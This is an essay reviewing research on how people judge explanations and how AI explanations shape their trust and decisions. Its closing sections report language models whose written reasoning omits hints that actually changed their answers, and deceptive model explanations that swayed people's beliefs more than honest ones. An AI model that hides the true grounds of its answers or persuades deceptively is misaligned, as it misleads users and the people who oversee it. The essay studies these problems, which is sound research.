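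A single cause often explains more facts as well. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes an early experiment about Cheryl, who feels nauseous and tired and has gained weight. People who heard only about her nausea preferred a stomach virus as the explanation. When they heard about all three symptoms, they strongly preferred pregnancy. They also preferred pregnancy to a combination of a virus, glandular fever and a lack of exercise.

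These choices may reflect good judgement about probability. When researchers multiplied the probabilities people gave for the virus, the fever and the lack of exercise, the result was lower than the probability they gave for pregnancy. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. People judged a disease to be a better explanation when it accounted for three symptoms than when it accounted for one, even though they had been told that the patient had the disease and so did not need to treat the number of symptoms it explained as evidence for it.

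People can also prefer a narrower explanation when the broader one makes predictions that nobody has checked. Suppose a patient has an abnormal level of alanine in the blood. One disease affects only alanine, while an equally common disease also affects valine, and the valine test isn't back yet. The missing result favours neither disease, but people tend to choose the one that affects only alanine. Lombrozo reports some evidence that they assume the valine level is normal because abnormal levels are rare.

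### When people want more causes

Alien diseases are unlike most things that people want explained. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* describes an experiment that used real questions, such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of its one-child policy. One explanation was that ethnic minorities and rural areas were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fines. Participants preferred an explanation that just joined these two together.

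The paper itself proposes that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. In its first study, 286 people read either one or three pieces of good news about events such as a university's very good year. Those who read three expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex (5.59 against 4.95 out of 9). The difference could arise because three facts take more explaining than one, so another study kept the number of facts the same. People expected a more complex explanation when one fact was good and the other bad than when both were good or both were bad (5.67 against 5.15). But this could also be a sensible expectation about causes, since one cause is more likely to explain two improvements than an improvement and a decline.

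The third study, in which 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written, only partly supports matching. For each additional point of complexity on a ten-point scale, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points when the event was complex and by 0.24 when it was simple. People therefore preferred more complex explanations even for simple events, but less strongly. The more complex explanations generally gave more detail about one or two causes rather than adding causes, so the study is better evidence about detail than about the kind of simplicity that Lombrozo measured.

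People also have different tasks in the two lines of research. Treda's doctor has to find out which diseases are present, and each additional disease in the diagnosis is another claim that could be false. Someone who reads about China may accept that all the stated causes are real and ask whether they are enough to explain what happened.

These standards can conflict. Suppose two independent causes are each present half the time, and an event can't occur without at least one of them. Either cause alone makes the event 40% likely, and both together make it 64% likely. The explanation with both causes makes the event less surprising, but the chance that both are present and the event occurs is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.16. The chance that the first is present and the event occurs, whether or not the second is present, is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.26. Someone who prefers the longer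 explanation because it accounts better for the event is right, but thinking it is more likely to be true is the same mistake people made about Linda the bank teller.

### Error or sound inference

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that simplicity, breadth and similar qualities correspond to parts of a single Bayesian calculation. For two facts, it looks like this, where the probabilities of the facts assume that the explanation is true:

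support = prior × P(fact 1) × P(fact 2) × [P(both facts) ÷ (P(fact 1) × P(fact 2))]

Simplicity belongs in the prior, because a person can judge it before seeing any facts. The next two terms measure how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call the term in brackets co-explanation, which measures how well the explanation links the facts together. They add the logarithms of the terms instead of multiplying the terms themselves, which ranks explanations in the same order.

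Suppose a bank's program stops two of a customer's transfers on the same day. One theory is that it stops every transfer on half of all days, and another is that it stops half of all transfers at random. Under both theories, each stop has a probability of 0.5, but the probability of both stops together is 0.5 under the first theory and only 0.25 under the second. The term in brackets is 2 for the first theory and 1 for the second. If the customer initially thought the second theory was four times as likely as the first, perhaps because it was simpler, they should now think it only twice as likely.

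Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that people reason badly when they get the balance between these terms wrong. For example, a conspiracy theorist may give too much weight to links between facts and too little to simplicity.

This framework helps to identify what people disagree about, but it can't show that a preference for simplicity is justified, because almost any such preference can go into the prior. Whether the preference is justified depends on what the person already knows. Without base rates, it was reasonable for Lombrozo's students to guess that diseases are rare and choose one disease over two. Students who knew the base rates already had the right prior for each disease, so an extra factor of four in favour of one disease counted simplicity twice.

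People also seem to like simple explanations for reasons unrelated to probability. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* (Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, 2022), 233 people rated one-disease and two-disease explanations from 0 to 100. The simpler ones scored 36 points higher. About 27 points of this difference remained after controlling for people's own estimates of how common the diseases were and how reliably they caused the symptoms. In a second study, people were told these probabilities instead of estimating them. Simplicity then had less effect on how probable they found an explanation, but about as much effect as before on how satisfying they found it.

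When two explanations fit the data equally well, there is a good statistical reason to prefer the simpler one, because a more flexible explanation can fit accidents as well as real patterns. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* tested whether people have this preference by asking them which of two shapes had produced a set of points. When the points were equally close to both shapes, people tended to choose the simpler one. They still favoured the simpler shape when asked to choose the closer one, although the preference was then a disadvantage. Neural networks trained on this second task lost the preference. The study used only four pairs of shapes, but it suggests that preferring simplicity is a useful habit that people find hard to turn off.

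### How long a rule should be

Designers of programs that explain their outputs with rules must decide how many conditions each rule should have. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) questioned the common assumption that shorter rules are more convincing. They collected about 3,000 judgements online and found no strong preference for shorter rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some subject areas.

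This isn't surprising, because the conditions in a rule, unlike Treda's diseases, aren't hidden causes that might turn out to be absent. A customer who reads "flagged because the account is new and the transfer was made at night" can check both conditions, so the probabilistic argument against additional causes doesn't apply to this one decision. The extra detail may also make the rule more persuasive, as it did with explanations of everyday events and may do with long chatbot answers.

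Persuasiveness is a poor guide to how well a rule predicts the program's other outputs. Suppose the program flags 60 of 100 transfers from new accounts, including 12 of the 20 made at night. The rule "new account" and the longer rule "new account and at night" are both right 60% of the time, but the longer one covers only a fifth as many transfers. If the program had flagged 18 of the 20 night transfers, the longer rule would be right 90% of the time, which might justify its narrower coverage. Readers can't tell from the wording which situation applies, so the designer should state how many cases a rule covers and how often it is right.

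Making a rule longer can narrow or broaden it. A condition added with "and" can reduce the number of cases the rule covers but never increase it, and the reverse is true of "or". To measure the effect of length, researchers therefore need to compare short and long rules of equal breadth.

The preference for fewer unexplained causes could also lead people to favour an explanation that cites information the program never used. Suppose the program flags a transfer because the account has no payment history and no regular recipients. The explanation could add that both are true because the account is new. If people judge this version as they judged the three alien diseases, they will find it more satisfying. It may be true of the account, but the program may never have received the account's age. The customer could then expect the flags to stop after a few months, even though they will continue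 until the account has a payment history and regular recipients.

Conditions that require something to be absent need particular care. If the program flags large transfers only when the customer hasn't confirmed them by phone, people may remember "large" and forget the missing confirmation. The machine experiment suggests calling such transfers "unconfirmed" to give the absence its own name.

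## What people infer about a system from its explanations

A designer can't learn what a customer will conclude from a rule by counting the transfers it covers. A customer who reads "flagged because the account is new" may expect the program to flag every new account, or only those the customer would find suspicious. Several research groups have studied such conclusions by asking people to predict a system's outputs and then modelling how they make those predictions.

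### Comparing a heatmap with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people start by expecting an AI to give the answer they would give. They call this belief projection. When people see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift towards the label whose imagined map is more similar:

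P(label given map) = P(label) × fit ÷ (sum of the same product over all labels)

fit = exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

P(label) is what people expect without a map. Similarity is 1 if the two maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. The exponential comes from Shepard's law of generalisation, which holds that people's willingness to extend a response from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar. The generalised context model of categorisation uses the same curve.

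In one trial, people had to say whether a network had labelled a picture "toaster" or "quill". They leaned towards "toaster" until they saw the map, then switched to "quill", the correct answer. To see how the formula produces such a switch, suppose people initially think "toaster" is 80% likely. Suppose also that the map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one they would draw for a quill, and that λ is 5. Seeing the map then multiplies the odds of "quill" by e^2.5, or about 12. The odds go from 1 to 4 to about 3 to 1, which raises the probability of "quill" from 20% to about 75%.

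Only the difference between the similarities matters. Suppose a map for the magpie photograph highlights only the lawn. It would look equally unlike the maps people would draw for a magpie and for a crow, so by this theory it wouldn't change which label they expect. The map could be perfectly faithful and still not help them predict the output.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs and ResNet-50, an image network from the mid-2010s that had labelled 30 of them correctly. They asked 41 people to predict which of two labels the network had chosen without seeing a map, and 46 others to do so with one. Other groups outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label. People without maps expected the network to choose the correct label 73% of the time. The maps made predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate where the network was wrong, and about 3 points less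 accurate where it was right. People did worse with the map than without it on 33 of the photographs.

Across the photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of .86 with people's answers. Some of this agreement comes from people's initial expectations, which the researchers measured on the same photographs, but the full theory did significantly better than those expectations alone. It also did better than a version that added up pixel-by-pixel differences and a version that replaced Shepard's curve with one that doesn't fall steadily. Newer networks make fewer mistakes on such photographs, but the theory is about how people read the maps.

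The 73% is weaker evidence for belief projection, because the labels were easy for people. Someone who expects an AI to agree with them and someone who just expects it to be accurate would give the same answers. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, avoided this problem by using economic choices that have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take. People made each choice themselves and then predicted what GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, would choose for a human user. Their predictions followed this pattern:

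prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Someone who predicted the AI perfectly would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose people invest £50 on average, the AI invests £30, ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.25. A person who would invest £80 then predicts £57, and a person who would invest £20 predicts £33. The second prediction is close to the AI's £30 only because that person would invest a similar amount.

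In every problem, people's average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's actual choice. Individuals' predictions were also highly correlated with their own choices, about as strongly as when they predicted other people's choices. People with more experience of such systems were no more accurate. Newer models may make choices closer to what people expect, but He and colleagues think people will keep projecting their own preferences. This seems likely, since people with different preferences can't all be right about the same output.

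### A simulated reader of scores

Yang and colleagues predict the average response to a map, whereas *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) models individual readers, who may use the same explanation in different ways. Participants predicted which of two labels an AI had given to a five-column row of data about wine, forests or people's incomes. Some saw no explanation, some saw how important each column was, and others saw signed scores that also showed which label each column supported.

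Twenty students first did the task while thinking aloud. With signed scores, they all roughly added up the scores for each label. With unsigned scores, they used several strategies, and one student gave up on the scores because "sometimes it was wrong anyway". The researchers turned these strategies into a program and fitted it to the answers of 335 people recruited online. The table shows which strategy best matched people who saw unsigned scores, with the range across the three datasets. It leaves out people whose answers looked random, about 14% of all participants.

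| Strategy | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Guess which label each column favours, then add up the scores | 37–39% |
| Ignore the scores and look at the same few columns each time | 22–35% |
| Find the columns with the highest scores and recall cases with similar values there | 18–37% |
| Look for patterns in the scores and ignore the values | 3–7% |

Adding up the scores worked best. Between a fifth and a third of the sessions best matched a strategy that did not use the explanation on the screen.

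The program, CoAX, is an exemplar model with a limited memory, so older cases count for less:

influence of a past case = exp(−α × distance) ÷ √(time since the person saw it)

A case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar one from a minute ago, and the program forgets a case once it is old enough. Simulated people differ in α, the number that sets how much distance matters, and in how old a case must be before it is forgotten.

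Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning methods. The table shows their measure of fit as the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the answers people chose. It also shows the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises models for having more adjustable parameters. A lower BIC is better.

| Explanation | CoAX | Best alternative | BIC, CoAX | BIC, best alternative |
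|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 56% | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Unsigned scores | 68% | 55% | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Signed scores | 73% | 65% | 25.7 | 21.3 |

CoAX fits best in every row by the first measure. When the comparison accounts for its extra flexibility, it leads only slightly in the first two rows, and a small neural network fits better for signed scores. The accuracy of simulated groups matched that of the real groups very closely (r = .99), but the researchers had fitted the simulated people to the same data. CoAX's main advantage is that it represents recognisable strategies, so a designer can see why a simulated reader goes wrong.

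### Rules against weights

An explanation can also describe a whole model instead of one output. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two common forms. Weights are numbers that the reader multiplies by the value in each column before adding up the results. Rules form a decision tree, with branches such as "alcohol above 11". Both approximated a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms, and the researchers chose cases so that the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time.

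The study began with interviews with 24 students. Then 340 people recruited online saw explanations in the form of rules, weights or a mixture of the two. They predicted the network's label for 40 cases, then tried to change its label in another 40 by editing one column. The explanation was visible in only some of the trials.

With the rules visible, people predicted 78.7% of the mushroom labels and 74.8% of the wine labels correctly. When they had to remember the rules, they got 63.9% right for both. People who had seen weights did about as well from memory as with the weights visible. For mushrooms, this may be because the weights helped little even when visible, as people got only 65.6% right with them. For wine, people who remembered weights got 72.3% right, significantly more than those who remembered rules.

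Changing the label was much harder. For wine, 43.6% of edits succeeded among people who had seen weights and 26.8% among those who had seen rules. People who had seen rules tended to make smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past the tree's threshold. But the tree only approximated the network, whose real boundary could be further away. A bank customer who follows a simplified rule exactly could fail for the same reason.

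The simulated user in this study, CoXAM, chooses among seven strategies by weighing accuracy against effort:

value = probability of success − γ × seconds needed

Following the wine tree takes 9.1 seconds, and estimating the effects of the weights takes 11.1 seconds. If saving one second is worth as much as one percentage point of accuracy, the tree is the better choice unless the weights are more than two points more accurate. When simulated users saw both forms, they mostly followed the tree, although the weights were slightly more accurate for wine. In the editing task, they often repeated an earlier change, which was quick but worked badly.

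CoXAM's accuracy in predicting labels correlated at .91 with people's accuracy across 12 conditions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For editing, the correlation was .72 and the typical error was 5.5 points. CoXAM is therefore a better guide to whether people can predict an output than to whether they can change one.

### Before a user study

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to explain its fraud program with rules or weights. Before recruiting anyone, its designers could test both versions on simulated customers, using the bank's own data. They could check how many columns to show, or whether customers would need the rule in front of them. If the simulation suggested that many readers would ignore the scores, the designers could add signs to them or write a short tutorial on adding them up.

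Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with CoAX. They predict, for instance, that signed scores start helping readers within the first few cases, while readers without an explanation need more practice. They present these results as hypotheses and recommend testing them on real users.

Simulated users can only use the strategies their designers gave them, which in both programs came from interviews with students. The studies also hid the meaning of the labels, replacing "low-quality wine" with "Label 1" or "Type 1". This reduced the influence of people's existing beliefs, which Yang and colleagues' theory starts from. Bank customers have strong opinions about what makes a transfer suspicious. Simulated customers without those opinions could interpret an explanation correctly when real customers would misread it, so the simulation is more useful for rejecting bad designs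 than for approving good ones.

### From one answer to the next

Most people who use a language model see its answers but no scores or rules, and they decide from those answers what else to ask it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how people infer from a model's answer to one question how it will do on others. To measure this, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them whether it had answered a different question correctly, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including chemistry, law and logic puzzles.

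For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, doesn't affect what people expect in arithmetic. Wrong answers mattered more than right ones. A small language model, BERT, learned to predict when people would change their estimates. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it identified the one that did about 81% of the time. It predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

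These habits can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users notice that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. They assume that the second can do all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

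Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions to estimate what people would expect of eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392. The score adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, so at this setting it mainly measures how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. People doubted GPT-4's wrong answers slightly less than Alpaca's, but GPT-4 gave fewer of them, so its last place doesn't mean that it made more damaging mistakes.

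### Why uneven ability misleads people

In a smaller test with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues didn't tell people whether a person or an AI had given each answer. People's expectations were more accurate when a person had given it. People seem to generalise in a way that suits human abilities, and *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) explains why this fails for machines.

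Suppose a strong student gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 60% and 10%. A wrong answer to an easy question is then eight times as likely to come from the weak student (40% against 5%), but a wrong answer to a hard question is only 2.25 times as likely (90% against 40%). So it makes sense to judge a student harshly for an easy mistake. Now suppose a strong AI gets 80% of questions right and a weak one 50%, however hard people find the questions. Any wrong answer is then 2.5 times as likely to come from the weak AI. Someone who judges an AI as they would a student will be far too pessimistic after an easy mistake, and too optimistic after a correct answer to a hard question.

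Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people predict ChatGPT 3.5's performance on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67% right. The problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others, but the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on them. The drop they expected was about half as large as the one another group expected when predicting a person's answers. Participants also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

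Practice didn't always correct this. In another experiment, people gave each of 60 problems to either a human or an AI and saw whether the answer was right. Humans got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. The best plan was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which gives 72% correct overall, compared with 66% for the AI alone. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

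The same reasoning can put people off a good system. In one study, parents and expectant parents saw useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. When asked which car seat to buy, for example, the chatbot might discuss where to install the seat, or it might recommend baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but people who saw answers like the baby food recommendation were less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot afterwards (39% against 49%).

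People may even expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 people answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimate how another person or an AI had done. Without feedback, people thought the AI had got 3.0 more of the 12 questions right than they had, and that another person had got 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics. Even after feedback on 15 sets of questions, they rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

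The language models in these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones have different strengths and weaknesses, but the mistake doesn't depend on any particular weakness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that the value of an uneven system depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable. A higher average can make the remaining weaknesses harder to find, because users see fewer errors to learn from.

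Asking a system which tasks it can complete only partly helps people judge its abilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Designers could instead publish success rates for each type of question. These would probably mislead people less than a few striking examples, since people infer too much from an easy question that the system got wrong or a hard one that it got right.

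## Whether AI systems should give the explanations people find reasonable

People draw conclusions from explanations whether or not the designer intended them, so it seems sensible to give explanations of a kind that people already find reasonable. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. People's preferences among explanations are stable enough to design for.
2. Explanations that people like leave them understanding more.
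3. People who understand more make better decisions.
4. A designer can put the system's actual grounds in the preferred form without saying anything false.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If only the second were false, a bank's explanations could please its customers but leave them as confused as before. If only the fourth were false, the bank would have to mislead its customers to please them.

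### Whether preferences are stable enough

Some of the preferences psychologists have found, such as the preference for fewer unexplained causes, appear in many experiments. But preferences also vary with the person and the subject. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no AI training. The robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food, and all three made the same moves. The first gave reasons in chatty English. The second only announced its next move, for example "I will move right". The third displayed the unlabelled numbers that the program used to choose its moves. People ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and friendliness.

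Overall, people ranked the chatty robot first, the announcing robot second and the numerical robot last. But the AI students had about twice the other participants' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher, while the other participants had about twice the students' odds of ranking the announcing robot higher. The students also thought the numerical robot was more intelligent than the announcing one, although they found it harder to understand.

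The subject matters too. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much rarer disease of the arteries. The diagnosis came with one of three kinds of explanation or with none. Which explanation people got, if any, made no significant difference to trust for migraine (p = .65) or temporal arteritis (p = .09), though the result for temporal arteritis was closer to significance. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that explanations matter little when people already know the disease, and that designers should tailor them to each user. The evidence for tailoring is thin, because trust differed between the two diseases even among people who got no explanation (p = .006), so some of the difference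 came from the diagnosis itself.

A defender of the first premise can reply that these differences follow a pattern. Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons, and refused loan applicants in the study by Ahn and colleagues preferred explanations that pointed to something they lacked. A designer could therefore choose the form of explanation to suit the kind of user and the kind of question. This is a fair reply, but it makes the premise harder to apply, because the designer has to find out who is asking and why. The groups also agreed less than their shared liking for the robot suggests. Friendliness was the only measure on which people without AI training rated it significantly higher than the robot that announced its actions.

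### Whether people understand more after explanations they like

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and helicopters, on a scale from 1 to 7. Most gave themselves fairly high ratings. Their ratings fell after they tried to write a step-by-step account of how each device worked, and fell again after a question that tested their knowledge, such as how to pick the lock. After reading an expert's explanation, they decided they had understood very little at the start.

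Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It also occurs with natural processes, such as tides, and with political policies, but tends not to occur with plain facts or procedures. People are familiar with zips and know what they are for, and may mistake this for knowing how they work. Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion in 2021 among people who had read explanations from a program that predicts whether borrowers will repay.

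The illusion is a problem for the second premise because someone who has just read a pleasant explanation, like someone who has used a zip for years, feels that they understand but has not yet had that feeling tested. A satisfaction questionnaire records this untested feeling.

Eiband and colleagues reported in 2019 that even explanations with no content could raise trust in a system, much as the empty pension explanations satisfied people as well as the informative ones did. The announcing robot's statements were nearly empty, since anyone could see which way it was moving, but people without AI training took them as a sign that it knew what it was doing. Some also took the unlabelled numbers as a sign of higher intelligence, and one "deemed it to be intelligent" because the output made no sense to them. Many of the AI students mistakenly believed that they could use the numbers to debug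 the robot, but the numbers only ranked the available moves and did not show why the program had come to prefer one.

Liking and understanding did go together in research by Martens and colleagues, which used a language model to turn feature attributions into short stories. People found the stories more convincing than the original attributions about nine times out of ten, and they also understood the model's reasoning much better. But most people can't read raw feature attributions, so the result is stronger evidence for making explanations readable than for treating liking as a guide to understanding.

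Explanations can also make people more realistic about their own abilities. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could hand any task over to an AI. Those who had first read about the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. Testing what people do after an explanation, as this study did, is the best remedy for the illusion. If a designer asks users to predict the system's next output and then shows them the answer, both the designer and the users learn whether the users have understood.

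The second premise is therefore true of some explanations, but people's liking for an explanation doesn't reveal whether it is one of them.

### Whether understanding improves decisions

Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow wrong AI advice, and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. An explanation improves decisions if it helps people tell correct advice from wrong.

On average, explanations have helped very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. It used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

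| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations against AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means the average person with explained advice beats about 70% of people with no help. A difference of 0.09 means that person beats about 54% of people who got the same advice unexplained, where 50% would mean no benefit. So nearly all of the gain came from the advice itself. Even 0.09 is probably too high, because the studies with the most serious flaws found the largest effects. In the soundest studies the difference was 0.05 and not significant. Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly from one another.

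The evidence from medicine is also mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

These studies mostly tested heatmaps, scores and examples. A defender of the second and third premises might expect fluent text to work better. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this on 320 people. Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read its explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

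Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who read neutral explanations followed the predictions significantly more often than people who saw the predictions alone (p = .03), and much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations made people slower to decide but didn't raise agreement any further, perhaps because people found them overdone.

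Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a person follows 80% of its answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. The person is then correct 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. If an explanation makes them follow 90%, they are correct 66% of the time, although they have become no better at spotting errors. Accuracy can therefore rise just because people follow the AI more often. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people followed the AI more often, but without this gain in accuracy.

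*From Text to Trust* (2025) also tested analyses written by a language model for predictions of income and reoffending. These analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

One reply is that people need a chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but never found out the right answers, the combination did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they also got feedback, it tended to do better (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48).

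This is plausible, since feedback lets people discover which explanations accompany wrong answers. But only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Participants in the experiment with GPT-4o got feedback after every decision, and explanations still didn't help them. However, they made only 20 decisions after their practice rounds, which may be too few to learn from.

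Explanations have clearly helped people in some trials. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) found, in a trial with 4,302 people, that explanations improved how well they classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) found that heatmaps helped experts with visual inspection tasks. The explanations probably helped because people could check them. An inspector who sees a red patch on a component can check that spot for a scratch. Someone who reads that a student will fail because of poor health and many absences can agree that these are bad signs, but cannot check whether they will matter for this student.

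The third premise therefore holds mainly when an explanation points people to something they can check. Whether an explanation does this depends partly on the task, and doesn't predict which explanations people prefer.

### Whether the true grounds fit the preferred form

For some programs, the fourth premise is plainly true. The bank that adds up points can tell Maria that the program refused her and approved Tom because he has been in his job for longer, and this describes exactly what the program calculated. A short answer leaves things out, but that doesn't make it false unless it leads the reader to a false conclusion.

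The robots are a less comfortable case, because people's favourite explanation was invented and their least favourite was the only one that showed what the choice depended on. All three robots chose whichever move had the highest number. The chatty robot's sentences came from a separate program, designed to produce what a person might say while making the same moves.

The reasoning a language model writes before an answer may not reflect what produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways to test this: asking for the answer without the reasoning, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, inserting a mistake into it, or rewording it. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model didn't need the reasoning. If rewording alone changes the answer, something other than the stated content is affecting it.

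The best-known test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B but its reasoning never mentions the expert, the reasoning has left out the cause of the switch. Turpin and colleagues found such omissions in 2023, and Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that they were still common. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a comparison, which included DeepSeek-R1, in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That comparison used only one type of hint and one set of multiple-choice questions.

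Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked a finer question, which is whether a reader can tell from the text which steps mattered. They cut the reasoning of small Qwen models on mathematics problems into steps. After each step they had the model finish the problem 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then:

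advantage = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in sentences that look almost equally important. The first had no effect on its final answer. The second came just before the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

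Other language models then tried to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable ones did better than a simple baseline, but fell far short of the highest score the measurements allowed. Special training brought one model close to that limit, but only when the final answer was wrong. Du and colleagues didn't test human readers.

A step can have a low advantage and still be needed for the answer. If the model would have done an addition anyway, writing it down doesn't change the results of the 50 new attempts, even though the answer depends on that addition. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers can't find the turning points than that the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model got its answer. Du and colleagues also cite work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. If so, people should be most suspicious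 of a model's explanations when the question is easy for it.

A defender of the fourth premise can reply that designers could train models to explain themselves truthfully. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes one way to do this. If a model's reasoning names a decisive factor, researchers change that factor in the question and check whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies. For example, a model that says it refused Maria because of her income should approve her if her income rises enough and nothing else changes. If developers rewarded models for passing these checks, explanations would become more reliable about the factors they mention. But a model could pass and still omit the expert's hint, so the checks would also have to cover factors that the reasoning leaves out.

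Training a model on people's approval might make its explanations longer without making them truer. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate language models were when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

### Three positions

Some researchers would still start from people's preferences, including Woodcock and colleagues, who recommend tailoring explanations to each user. Much of the work that followed Miller's review does so too. The strongest argument for this approach is that an explanation nobody reads or understands can't help anyone, however faithful it is. But the company and the user may want different things from an explanation. Woodcock and colleagues note that a symptom checker's explanation is meant to create enough trust for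 people to follow its instructions, while patients want to know what is wrong with them. An explanation could create that trust by being persuasive, which is a risk if the system is wrong. Danry and colleagues found in 2025 that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

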